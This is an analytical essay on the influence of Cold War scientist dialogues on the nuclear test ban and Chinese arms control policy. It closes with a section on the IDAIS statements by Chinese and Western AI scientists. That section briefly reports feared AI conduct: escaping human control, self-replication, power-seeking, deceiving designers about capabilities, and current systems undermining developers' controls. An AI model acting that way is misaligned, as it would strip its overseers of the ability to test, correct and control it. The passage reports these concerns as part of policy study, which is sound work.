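Researchers study the ABM Treaty because it looks like a success. Choosing cases by the outcome to be explained, which political scientists call selecting on the dependent variable, can make ordinary features look like causes of success. The Soviet scientists had good contacts, met their American counterparts often and acted when their leaders were already interested in an agreement. All three probably helped, but scientists in many failed dialogues may have had the same advantages, and researchers cannot tell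 from one success how many did.

One defence is that a few very large successes may account for most of the good that Track II dialogues do. If so, a donor who can spread money over many projects has reason to want to know how much the best dialogues achieved, even if most achieve nothing. But this is much less useful for judging whether one particular group of scientists will succeed, since that depends on how often similar groups fail.

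A better defence is that a single case can show how influence works, even if it cannot show how often it happens. The ABM case shows in some detail that repeated private meetings can change the views of experts from a rival country. Historians could also choose Pugwash for its size and duration rather than its results, and then examine everything it attempted. Evangelista's book allows part of that comparison, because it also covers nuclear testing and conventional forces. Many of the same scientists wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, for example, but Brezhnev never agreed to one.

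## Why a centralised state was hard to reach and quick to act

The Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev (in 1958) and Mikhail Gorbachev (in 1985) stopped nuclear tests without waiting for the United States, but Brezhnev did not. Soviet scientists were in contact with American colleagues under all three leaders. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) uses the organisation of the Soviet state to explain when such contact could change policy.

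Before an outsider's idea becomes policy, someone must bring it to a person with the power to decide, and that person must get it carried out. In a centralised state the first step is hard, because only a handful of people decide about weapons and outsiders can rarely speak to them, but the second is easy, because lower officials are used to obeying. The United States is roughly the opposite. A physicist there can approach hundreds of legislators, their staff and several agencies, but persuading one of them achieves little, because the others can still block the proposal.

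When the centralised Soviet state opened up after 1989, supporters of disarmament could campaign much more freely, but Evangelista found that they became less effective at getting their policies implemented. A companion chapter, *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), opens with an explanation from Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister. He said that people carry out a directive only if they share an interest with the centre or feel tied to it by "obedience and fear".

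In the 1970s, political scientists assumed that private contacts across borders would matter most in democracies and least in military affairs. By that reasoning, Soviet security policy was one of the least likely places for such contacts to have an effect. Evidence of influence there is therefore stronger support for the view that they matter than similar evidence from an open country and a less guarded subject.

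Evangelista made his claim about centralised states conditional on a favourable policy window, which in practice depended heavily on a leader who was already looking for such ideas. Centralisation was not enough by itself. The Soviet state was still highly centralised under Brezhnev, yet the case for a complete test ban made no progress.

Party records that he found in Moscow show how hard the Soviet state was to reach. On 5 January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, the secretary general of Pugwash, wrote to a Soviet academician to propose a meeting in Geneva that might help resolve technical disagreements in the official test ban talks. Three weeks later the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences proposed to the Communist Party's Central Committee that a delegation be sent. On 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter, the senior party officials in the Committee's Secretariat considered whether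 a few scientists could attend.

### The test ban talks of 1958 to 1963

Khrushchev did not want scientists involved at first. According to Physics Today, American negotiators suggested in 1957 that scientists from East and West should work out how to monitor a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev called this a deliberate attempt to delay and argued that technical experts could not solve political problems. President Eisenhower refused to start political talks until the scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. Khrushchev gave way, and a Conference of Experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958.

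The experts studied four ways to detect a test, which the National Security Archive lists as air sampling, acoustics, electromagnetic signals and seismic waves. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect without permission. An underground test may release almost nothing, so monitors have to rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also cause. Large explosions are fairly easy to recognise, but a small one recorded thousands of kilometres away can look like a minor earthquake. The Soviet and American delegations disagreed about how often seismologists could tell the two apart, but they still produced an agreed report.

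American opponents of a ban then argued that the Soviets could cheat by setting off bombs in huge, deep caverns, which would muffle the signal by a factor of 300. By that estimate, a 30-kiloton bomb, twice the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, would shake the ground roughly as much as a tenth of a kiloton. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call these claims exaggerated in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, though all three are physicists who took part in later efforts to end testing, so they are not neutral. The claims still made it harder for American leaders to accept a ban that relied on distant instruments.

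The remedy was to let inspectors visit the sites of suspicious events, but the two governments could not agree on how many visits to allow. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three, compared with the 20 the United States suggested. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and accused the West of wanting to send "NATO spies". Two months later it walked out of the talks, after 353 meetings.

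A hypothetical example shows why the difference between three and 20 inspections mattered so much. If distant instruments recorded 100 doubtful events in the Soviet Union each year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors could not tell which to visit, 20 inspections would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one test. Three inspections would have about a one in seven chance, which might not deter a government that badly wanted to test. But to the Soviets, each extra visit meant more foreigners looking round a country that relied on hiding where its weapons were and how few it had.

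In 1962 Pugwash participants found a way to narrow the gap. *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) describes two conferences in England that year, a small one in Cambridge in August and a very different one in London in September. According to British Pugwash (2025), American and Soviet scientists at a meeting that year developed the idea of a "black box", a sealed, uncrewed container of instruments for monitoring seismic activity. The seal would make tampering hard to hide, and the host country would not need to accept permanent foreign staff. Instruments close to an event can also settle many cases that distant ones cannot. If the boxes cut the doubtful events in the example from 100 to 15, three inspections would have about a three in four chance of catching a test, slightly better than 20 inspections without the boxes.

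In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept three unmanned stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. The inspections revived a Soviet offer from 1960, but the stations were new and had been raised at a scientists' meeting only about three months earlier. This speed is one half of Evangelista's paradox about centralised states. The same concentration of power also let Khrushchev offer three inspections, withdraw the offer and renew it within two and a half years, so scientists who had persuaded him could not count on his continued support.

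The Americans lowered their demand to seven inspections in early 1963, but the two sides got no closer. American flexibility came from the government's own seismic research as well as from Pugwash. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed new results from that research the previous summer. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

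British Pugwash credits the 1962 meeting, and the international discussions that followed it, with influencing this treaty. The black boxes cannot have influenced it directly, because they were meant to monitor underground tests, which the treaty left out, but they may have helped to keep the talks going. Pugwash also gave itself generous credit for other proposals. In a newsletter, Pugwash (1964) saw "little doubt" that its work had inspired a Soviet plan, presented at the United Nations in 1962, for a minimum nuclear deterrent as a stage towards disarmament.

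In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019), a set of reviews by Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, the historian John Krige suggests that concern about radioactive fallout is a more promising place to look for Pugwash's influence. Early Pugwash meetings discussed the health effects of fallout, and the US State Department's history of the treaty links its origins to public attention to fallout. Fear of fallout would also explain why the treaty stopped the tests that spread most of it. But many other scientists and protesters were also warning about fallout, so nobody can say how much Pugwash contributed.

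The scientists had therefore given both governments a better way to monitor a complete ban, and at least one had adopted part of it. But they could not settle how much secrecy the Soviet Union would give up or how much risk of cheating the US Senate would accept, and on that narrow point Khrushchev had been right about technical experts.

### Velikhov, the moratorium and the seismic stations

Twenty years later, Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy, had the kind of access that most Pugwash participants lacked. The Soviet leadership had asked him to help review proposals for space-based missile defence. In December 1984 the Central Committee invited him to accompany Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain. Von Hippel and colleagues report that Velikhov afterwards became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took over as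 Soviet leader in March 1985.

Gorbachev's first nuclear arms control initiative was a moratorium on Soviet tests that began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He meant it to last until the end of the year but extended it through 1986. Von Hippel and colleagues compare it with Khrushchev's moratorium of 1958, which Eisenhower joined after five months, and do not credit Velikhov with proposing it. Other people were also pressing for a halt. Evangelista's account draws on an interview with Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who had joined Evgeny Chazov, a doctor to the Soviet leadership, in founding an international movement of physicians against nuclear war. Gorbachev could have found the idea in Soviet history or heard it from any of these people, so the moratorium is weak evidence for the influence of any one scientist.

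The evidence is much better for the monitoring that followed. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed that private groups set up a laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, and said they needed nobody's permission. Von Hippel, who was there, promised to look for Western partners. Thomas Cochran, an American physicist at an environmental group called the Natural Resources Defense Council, was developing a similar plan on his own. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran suggested that the Council and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and around the American one in Nevada.

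Velikhov did need permission after all, and he got it over a weekend, then signed an agreement with the Council's chairman. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July, roughly two months after Cochran proposed the idea, and began setting up three stations. In 1960 the party had taken seven weeks to consider whether Soviet scientists could attend a meeting in Geneva. The state was still centralised in 1986, but this time the request came from an adviser to its leader, and the leader supported it.

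Seismology had also improved since 1958. The team chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because explosions stand out better at those frequencies. In recordings made in Norway in September 1979, the signal from a distant earthquake dominates between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz. Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, a sharp peak appears about a minute later, which seismologists traced to a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan. The team put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

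This required Gorbachev to admit foreigners and their instruments to an area around a nuclear test site, although an earlier Soviet government had said that inspection would amount to spying. He did not have to trust the Americans' conclusions about Soviet tests, because the Soviet Union was not testing at the time. It is hard to see which other part of the Soviet government would have invited an American environmental group to Kazakhstan if Velikhov had not. This is the clearest case so far of scientists changing what the Soviet state did. The evidence goes beyond timing, because the plan came from an American and an identifiable Soviet scientist took it to the government before the government decided.

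Evangelista thinks the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 was probably also one reason why Gorbachev prolonged the moratorium and backed the seismic project. More broadly, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) objected that scholars had produced dozens of elaborate accounts of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few simple ones of its economic constraints. They included Evangelista's book among the studies of ideas. A struggling economy gives a leader good reason to want an end to the arms race and may explain why Gorbachev was receptive, but it explains much less well why he allowed American seismologists into Kazakhstan when he did.

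The project had far less effect on American testing. President Reagan did not join the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. The House of Representatives, impressed by the Soviet openness, had voted in August 1986 to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did not test. Supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996 but has still not entered into force.

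The American half of the seismic project shows how lower-level officials handle such work in a decentralised state. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista noted that most senior officials in Washington were unenthusiastic about the project but that their views seemed to have little effect. Middle-ranking and junior officials handled the paperwork under their normal rules. The export of sensitive equipment, which might have caused a political fight, went fairly smoothly, while routine visas for Soviet scientists ran into trouble. Von Hippel and colleagues add that the Council chairman's connections in the administration sped up some permissions. Senior officials did not stop the project, but none of them could have approved all of it in a weekend, and Soviet seismologists got to Nevada two years after the Americans had reached Kazakhstan.

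Even in Moscow, access did not always bring quick results. In 1987 Velikhov took an American delegation, including three members of Congress, to see a radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The US government said the radar broke the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was meant for early warning and was unsuitable for directing a battle, though the treaty did not allow an early-warning radar so far inside the country. Shevardnadze admitted the violation two years later, and the Soviet government began to tear the radar down.

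### What happened when the state opened

After 1989 supporters of a test ban could make themselves heard without an ally in the Kremlin. In Kazakhstan a mass movement against testing drew thousands to its demonstrations, and in October 1990 regional leaders in Arkhangelsk protested against a test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. But military officers could now argue in public too. Several who sat in the new Soviet parliament wanted to continue testing unless the United States also stopped, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the general staff, discussed testing on television.

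Evangelista pointed out that the opening also made it easier for opponents of arms control to form alliances across borders. Some American supporters of missile defence started to look for partners among Soviet officers and weapons designers, and the scientists who had worked with Velikhov no longer had the only foreign connections that mattered. Spector's *Top Scientists Send Nuclear Test Ban Plea To Bush, Yeltsin* reports that in June 1992 nine leaders of Pugwash wrote to Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, to ask for a permanent test ban. A letter from outside is a much weaker form of access than a seat on Gorbachev's plane. Evangelista observed that the American members of the network gained influence in Washington under President Clinton while their Russian counterparts lost it in Moscow.

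This half of the paradox is less well supported than the first. Within about two years, the Soviet state opened, ran out of money and broke up, and Velikhov's patron lost office. Any one of these could have weakened the scientists on its own. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, and Russia is not known to have resumed testing. The scientists got much of what they wanted, though by then the protesters in Kazakhstan and the American law of 1992 probably had more influence than they did.

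At least one proposal in this period was strikingly successful. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a weapons physicist and deputy minister of atomic energy, that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion.

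Neff's idea went from an unofficial meeting to a 20-year programme while the Russian state was at its weakest. This fits Shevardnadze's version of the argument better than Evangelista's, to which it looks like a counterexample. When the state could no longer command obedience, a proposal could still succeed if the people who had to carry it out stood to gain, and the atomic ministry badly needed the money. A test ban offered weapons designers no such reward. Scientists therefore need a strong state more when the people who must follow their advice stand to lose from it than when those people stand to gain.

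### Delegations that the state had chosen

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) found that delegates were often not independent, although Rotblat liked to say that they represented "nobody but ourselves". Officials in China and Czechoslovakia vetted delegates for political reliability, gave them instructions, and briefed and debriefed them. The Soviet Academy and the Moscow-backed World Peace Council strongly influenced the Czechoslovak group's activities. In the 2019 reviews, Krige similarly described Soviet delegates as carefully chosen by the authorities and prepared to follow the party line.

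The detailed evidence concerns the Chinese and Czechoslovak groups, because the collection edited by Kraft and colleagues has no chapter on the Soviet group. The party files of 1960 show that the Central Committee controlled who travelled, but they do not show what officials told the delegates to say. At the 1967 conference, a Soviet scientist and a Soviet officer disagreed publicly, which suggests that delegates had some room to speak for themselves, at least by then.

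Soviet officials also saw propaganda value in scientists who talked about peace. Kraft and colleagues consider Soviet attempts to steer arms control debates well documented, but their effect far from clear. American critics attacked Pugwash as a Communist front, while Soviet hardliners accused it of serving Western imperialism. Gorbachev surely chose to start his test moratorium on the Hiroshima anniversary for its effect on foreign opinion, but the moratorium also stopped Soviet tests for a year and a half.

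State control makes statements at meetings weaker evidence of what delegates believed. If a Soviet delegate defended missile defence at one conference and opposed it at a later one, he may have changed his mind, or an official in Moscow may have changed his instructions. His statements alone cannot show which happened. Internal documents are better evidence, but they also have problems. Evangelista himself described Millionshchikov's 1972 memorandum, which credited Pugwash with several treaties, as an attempt to justify continued government support.

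The state's control over its scientists also helped ideas reach the leaders. An official who debriefed a delegate could pass on what the Americans had said to people who would never have met an American physicist. The leaders had reason to take a report more seriously if it came from someone they had vetted. Soviet scientists who broke with the state lost this advantage. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then criticised the government openly, was in internal exile for most of Gorbachev's first two years in power, while Velikhov was advising him. Sakharov had more moral authority than Velikhov, but he could not have arranged for foreign seismologists to enter Kazakhstan.

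American participants were also less independent than they appeared. Members of the US delegation sometimes kept in close contact with the White House, partly because this made the Soviets take them more seriously. In the early 1960s the State Department barred some government advisers from pursuing direct contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Krige argued that nobody needed to prepare Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, because he could be relied on to express official Washington's views. If government ties disqualified scientists from influencing policy, they would have disqualified almost everyone at Pugwash, on both sides.

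The better objection is that a state that controls access to its leaders can choose which advice they hear. The Central Committee sent Velikhov to Britain with Gorbachev, and Gorbachev kept him as an adviser, presumably because he liked the advice. A leader who picks an agreeable expert may learn new methods without changing his aims. That matches the evidence from 1985 and 1986, when Gorbachev already wanted to limit nuclear weapons and the scientists mainly influenced how he pursued this, by giving him a practical way to show that he meant it.

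The state could also close the channel. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Czechoslovak group begged the committee that ran Pugwash not to discuss the invasion at its 1969 meeting. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended bitterly. Scientists who depend on the state for access have to avoid subjects that would lead the state to withdraw it.

### One owner for the weapons and the policy

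The Soviet government owned the test ranges, the laboratories, the missiles and the uranium. When Gorbachev announced that testing would stop, it stopped, because the people who disliked the decision worked for him. He did not have to persuade a separate owner who could lose money by complying or move the work elsewhere. Velikhov needed government approval for the seismic stations, and once he had it, he also had the land, the entry permits and the cooperation of the nearest military base.

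This made the scientists' task shorter but no easier, because they still had to find a leader who wanted their advice. Gorbachev could stop a nuclear test without writing a rule, checking whether companies followed it or punishing those that did not. A government has to do all three when companies own the technology, so the Soviet record provides little evidence of how expert advice fares in that situation.

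## What Chinese nuclear scientists achieved in arms control

China's nuclear weapons scientists are a closer precedent for its AI scientists than the Soviet Pugwash group, because they dealt with the same ruling party. Their case also includes a clear decision to examine, China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* describes this as the first time China agreed multilaterally to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. By then Chinese weapons scientists had been discussing arms control with American colleagues for eight years, and some of the Americans later claimed part of the credit.

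### From Pugwash to the weapons programme

The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended Pugwash conferences in the 1950s and another in Moscow in 1960. Zhou was the public face of China's interest in arms control, but *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) uses archives, interviews and Chinese memoirs to show that the people who built the bombs were more hostile to arms control.

In 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, the chief technical organiser of the bomb project, how China should respond to that year's partial test ban. Zhu called his report "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had done nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China had not yet tested anything and would have to start in the atmosphere. He advised the government to master underground testing quickly. President Eisenhower's science advisers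 had reasoned similarly in 1958, when they recommended a test ban partly because it would freeze the American lead in weapons design.

Contact resumed after President Nixon's visit to China in 1972. That May, as Stone recounts, the Federation of American Scientists sent the first scientific delegation to China in more than two decades. China wanted American physicists' knowledge. Richard Garwin lectured there on computers and low-temperature physics, and Wolfgang Panofsky of Stanford became the official adviser on a particle collider in Beijing. Both used their visits to raise arms control.

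By 1986 the weapons scientists had their own reason to talk to Americans, since doing so could help them anticipate foreign pressure on testing. That year Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, gave up atmospheric testing under international pressure and overruled the people in charge of the weapons programme. Zhu and his colleagues concluded that foreign politics could suddenly change their work. They also expected the United States to push soon for a ban on all nuclear tests, because American weapons designs were approaching their theoretical limits.

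### The dialogue between the academies

Panofsky chaired the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had held private talks with Soviet scientists during the 1980s. On 23 May 1988 he met about 30 Chinese scientists and defence analysts in Beijing, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. He told them that an earlier group of American scientists had helped persuade the Soviet Union to limit missile defences, and that this benefited China because its small arsenal could still deter an attack. When one listener asked whether CISAC's advice influenced American decisions, Panofsky answered that he could not be certain.

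The president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the meeting but could not approve another one. Approval depended on Zhu, who had stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese-American Nobel laureate who had known Zhu since the 1940s, arranged a lunch between Zhu and Panofsky and wrote to a marshal who still had influence over nuclear policy. Zhu then obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

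Six Chinese specialists met a CISAC delegation that October. They reported every night to Zhu, who suggested which questions to ask and which opinions to express. Panofsky, who did not know this, gave Zhu a short account of the talks at the closing banquet and noted in his diary that Zhu did not seem interested in the details.

After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, the talks apparently stopped for two years. In 1991 the Chinese side set up the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control as a permanent counterpart to CISAC, with Zhu as chairman. Its first sponsor was the commission that ran China's defence research and industry, where Zhu held a senior post. A nominally non-governmental peace association later took over as sponsor, but all the members were government employees. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* still lists the programme as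 in progress.

The man directing the Chinese scientists was himself an official, so their discussions certainly reached officials, which was the hardest step to document in the Soviet case. It is much less clear whether anything he heard changed his advice.

### What China still wanted from testing

The Chinese scientists had specific objections to a ban. At the October meeting, Hu Side, from the institute that designed China's warheads, argued that a treaty allowing tests below ten kilotons would have little military meaning. He said the main problem in designing a hydrogen bomb was the primary, the small first-stage nuclear explosion that sets off a much larger second one, and that the primary was usually below ten kilotons. Even a one-kiloton limit would leave room for experiments. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their tests to between one and three a year.

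At the May meeting, a Chinese participant said that China would prefer a quota of tests for each country to a complete ban, because it needed tests to check that its weapons were reliable. China carried out 45 tests in just under 32 years, about 1.4 a year, so a quota of one to three a year would hardly have slowed its testing. The superpowers tested far more often and would have had to cut back the most. The American ambassador and his staff had not heard of the idea until Panofsky described it to them, so the US government at least learned something new about China's position from the talks.

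Zhu and his colleagues also advised their government to test faster before a ban arrived. Wang reports that they persuaded it to speed up underground testing in 1986 and to start a second accelerated series in 1992. The first advice came before the dialogue with CISAC, so the dialogue cannot have prompted it. Wang's sources are a biography titled "Our father Zhu Guangya" and a magazine profile published around the time of Zhu's death, and both may exaggerate Zhu's role.

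However, the test record is consistent with this account. China tested six times between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its average rate, while its diplomats were negotiating the ban in Geneva. It had tested at a similar pace in the late 1970s, but this time it did so despite strong foreign criticism. Wang says the second series of tests was used to perfect a neutron bomb, which kills mainly through radiation, and to make some of the new warheads smaller and ready for use.

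### Learning or adaptation

In his 1996 article "Learning versus adaptation", the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked which of these explained the changes in Chinese arms control policy. A government learns if it changes its beliefs about what makes it secure, and adapts if it keeps those beliefs but changes its tactics to suit new circumstances. Either could lead China to sign a treaty, so telling them apart requires evidence of what Chinese officials and scientists argued beforehand and when they gave way. For the test ban, it helps to separate two kinds of adaptation.

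| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Weapons scientists and leaders come to believe that China is safer without tests, and stop asking for more | A few military specialists accepted that a ban was coming, but the weapons institutes wanted to continue testing |
| Adaptation to technical progress | China delays the treaty while tests are still useful and signs once it has the results it needs | The main concessions came after China said it would test only once more |
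| Adaptation to foreign pressure | China signs when holding out would damage its standing, even if its weapons scientists object | The leadership sided with the Foreign Ministry against the weapons institutes |

Gill and Medeiros reconstructed the internal debate partly from interviews in Beijing. The military and the weapons institutes did not oppose the treaty in principle, but argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign. The United States had carried out many more tests and was spending heavily on ways to keep its warheads reliable without them. If it also built effective missile defences, China might lose the ability to retaliate. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake. It added that the treaty would encourage American and Russian disarmament and help keep the peace that China's economy needed. The leadership accepted the ministry's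 case.

The two sides were not neatly divided. Early in 1996 a former foreign minister called the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions "unreasonable". Two years earlier Zou Yunhua, an army officer who assisted Zhu on arms control, had written that a ban was inevitable. *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (Zou 1999) identifies her as a senior colonel who had served on the Chinese delegation to the test ban talks. She attended both 1988 meetings with Panofsky and later spent time at his laboratory. She is the likeliest example of a Chinese official whom the dialogue influenced. But her prediction was about what other countries would do, and anyone who followed the news could have made it without coming to think that the ban was good for China.

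China faced heavy foreign pressure. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, Central Asian governments protested about the effects on their environment, and after January 1996 China was the only country still testing. But the aid cut came too late to explain the original decision. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an insider's account of the talks, records that China promised in October 1993 to help conclude a treaty no later than 1996. Gill and Medeiros infer that the leadership had decided in principle to sign by then. Later pressure may have stopped it from going back on the promise.

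China's conduct in Geneva suggests that the weapons scientists gained time for more tests. Its negotiators asked for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used in large excavations, and objected to the proposed inspections. Gill and Medeiros think that these demands slowed the talks and gave the military a chance to continue testing. In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections. It carried out the last test on 29 July and declared a moratorium within hours. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, noted that every nuclear state had a strategy for protecting its arsenal from the treaty. France and Britain, for example, wanted to keep the right to carry out safety tests.

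China may also have given up little by accepting the ban. In 1999 the Chinese government said that it had mastered neutron bombs and small warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. It was answering American charges that it had stolen the designs, so it had a motive to date its success early. Mastering a design also falls short of having a warhead ready for a missile, which may be why the scientists still wanted the later tests. Johnston argued in the mid-1990s, in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, that China could double or triple its nuclear forces. He counted arms control commitments among the four things that would decide whether it did, so on that view the treaty was a real constraint.

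On this evidence, foreign pressure and the Foreign Ministry's arguments best explain why China signed, and the needs of the test programme best explain why it waited until the summer of 1996. Learning is the weakest of the three explanations for the decision to sign. Gill and Medeiros observe that China's public reasons for signing concerned its national interests, not a new belief in cooperative security. But China still supports the ban. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* reports that the government's latest white paper calls for upholding the treaty. Because China has far less test data than the United States and might gain more from a return to testing, its continued support may mean that some beliefs did change later, or only that China still cares about its reputation.

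### What the Americans claimed

Garwin, CISAC's longest-serving member, wrote in 2014 that the dialogue's achievements included China's signature of the test ban. Panofsky made the narrower claim that the discussions had probably helped persuade China to stop defending peaceful nuclear explosions and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. But Chinese negotiators were still asking for such explosions to be allowed after the test ban talks opened in 1994, which counts against the first part of his claim.

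He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had worked on the Chinese bomb, argued with Panofsky about peaceful nuclear explosions and later came to oppose them. He said he changed his mind because of the pollution they would cause, not because of Panofsky's arguments. People do not always credit someone they have argued with, so Panofsky may still have influenced him. Wang thinks the dialogue may have helped bring about both treaties, but he accepts that its effect is hard to judge because Chinese archives are closed.

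Wang also sees a personal transformation in Zhu. At a meeting with CISAC in California in 1991, Zhu said the military significance of nuclear weapons "has been exaggerated" and welcomed the idea that their only purpose was to deter their use by others. This was a striking statement from a bomb maker, but it was close to China's official no-first-use policy, and a year later Zhu was urging his government to speed up its nuclear tests. He may have meant what he said, since a country can want few nuclear weapons and still want to be sure they work.

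A recent Chinese account makes his behaviour look less contradictory. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, argues that China, as the weaker side in an unequal nuclear relationship, developed its own tradition of arms control. This tradition protects the modernisation of China's forces, puts military capability ahead of reassuring rivals, and maintains a high level of secrecy. Wu warns against assuming that theories drawn from American and Soviet experience apply everywhere. If he is right, Chinese scientists could participate fully in arms control talks without adopting the beliefs of their American counterparts.

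### What they built, and what their position allowed

The dialogue had a clearer effect on Chinese expertise. In 1990 Zhu enlarged the defence commission's arms control staff, and he helped make arms control physics a branch of applied physics with its own students. A missile specialist who took part in the October 1988 talks started similar studies among China's aerospace experts. In the late 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Garwin says the academies' dialogue had brought experts from these laboratories together for the first time.

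The laboratory programme came closer than anything else in this history to changing what technical staff did at work. It ended in 1999, amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American nuclear secrets. Later unofficial talks also depended on the two governments. CGSR, a research centre at an American weapons laboratory, reports that a US defence agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on one series of talks. The agency stopped funding the series in 2019 because fewer Chinese participants were coming and China would not agree to official talks.

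In the terms of epistemic community theory, the weapons scientists had more access to the state than most experts do, and a near-monopoly on technical knowledge. Only they could tell the leadership how many more tests China's warheads needed, and the Foreign Ministry did not set up its own arms control department until 1997, after the treaty was finished. The leadership still overruled them on whether to sign, because how much diplomatic isolation China should accept was not a technical question. Their near-monopoly gave them more influence over when China signed and the tests it completed beforehand.

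Chinese nuclear scientists gained both their access and their knowledge by working for the programme they advised on. That work gave them a reason to protect the programme, and their best-documented advice was to speed up testing before a ban could stop it. The state owned the laboratories and the test site, as in the Soviet Union, and when the leadership chose to stop testing anyway, the same scientists had to carry out the decision.

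## Whether Chinese AI scientists share a diagnosis with each other and with foreign colleagues

China's nuclear weapons scientists all worked for one programme and knew the same test results. The Chinese AI scientists who sign international warnings work at universities, state-backed institutes and companies, and they formed their views of the danger in different ways. To count as an epistemic community, they would have to share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim.

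In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the hundreds who signed. The statement gives no cause, evidence or remedy, so someone who fears engineered viruses and someone who fears AI that disobeys humans could both sign it in good faith.

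### The five IDAIS statements

The statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety are much more specific.

| Meeting | Causes of danger | Evidence | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse; future systems that escape human control | Users can easily bypass safety filters | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
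| Beijing, March 2024 | The same, growing as AI approaches human intelligence | No specific findings | Five red lines, which developers must show their systems will not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | The same, made worse by the lack of a science of control | Expert forecasts that such systems will arrive within decades | Safety cases, emergency plans, methods for verifying developers' claims |
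| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people and escape control | Cases of current systems undermining their developers' controls | Safety evaluations, verifiable red lines, research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by criminals, terrorists and others; loss of control later | AI that finds flaws in every major operating system; controlled studies of help with virology | Testing before release, delayed release, identity checks, removal of dangerous biology from training data |

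The Oxford text appears in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Its signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", but did not explain why a system would do so. Five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they named the conduct they feared. No AI system should:

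- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

The ban on deception protects the other four bans, because a developer cannot test whether a system would violate them if the system hides what it can do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) went further, arguing that tests give only a coarse understanding of a model. It called for developers of the most capable models to produce a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design is safe.

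The Shanghai signatories were the first to describe the danger as present. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says that earlier statements had placed most of the risk in the future, while the Shanghai signatories claimed that some systems already undermine their creators' safety efforts. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, so it is not a neutral observer.

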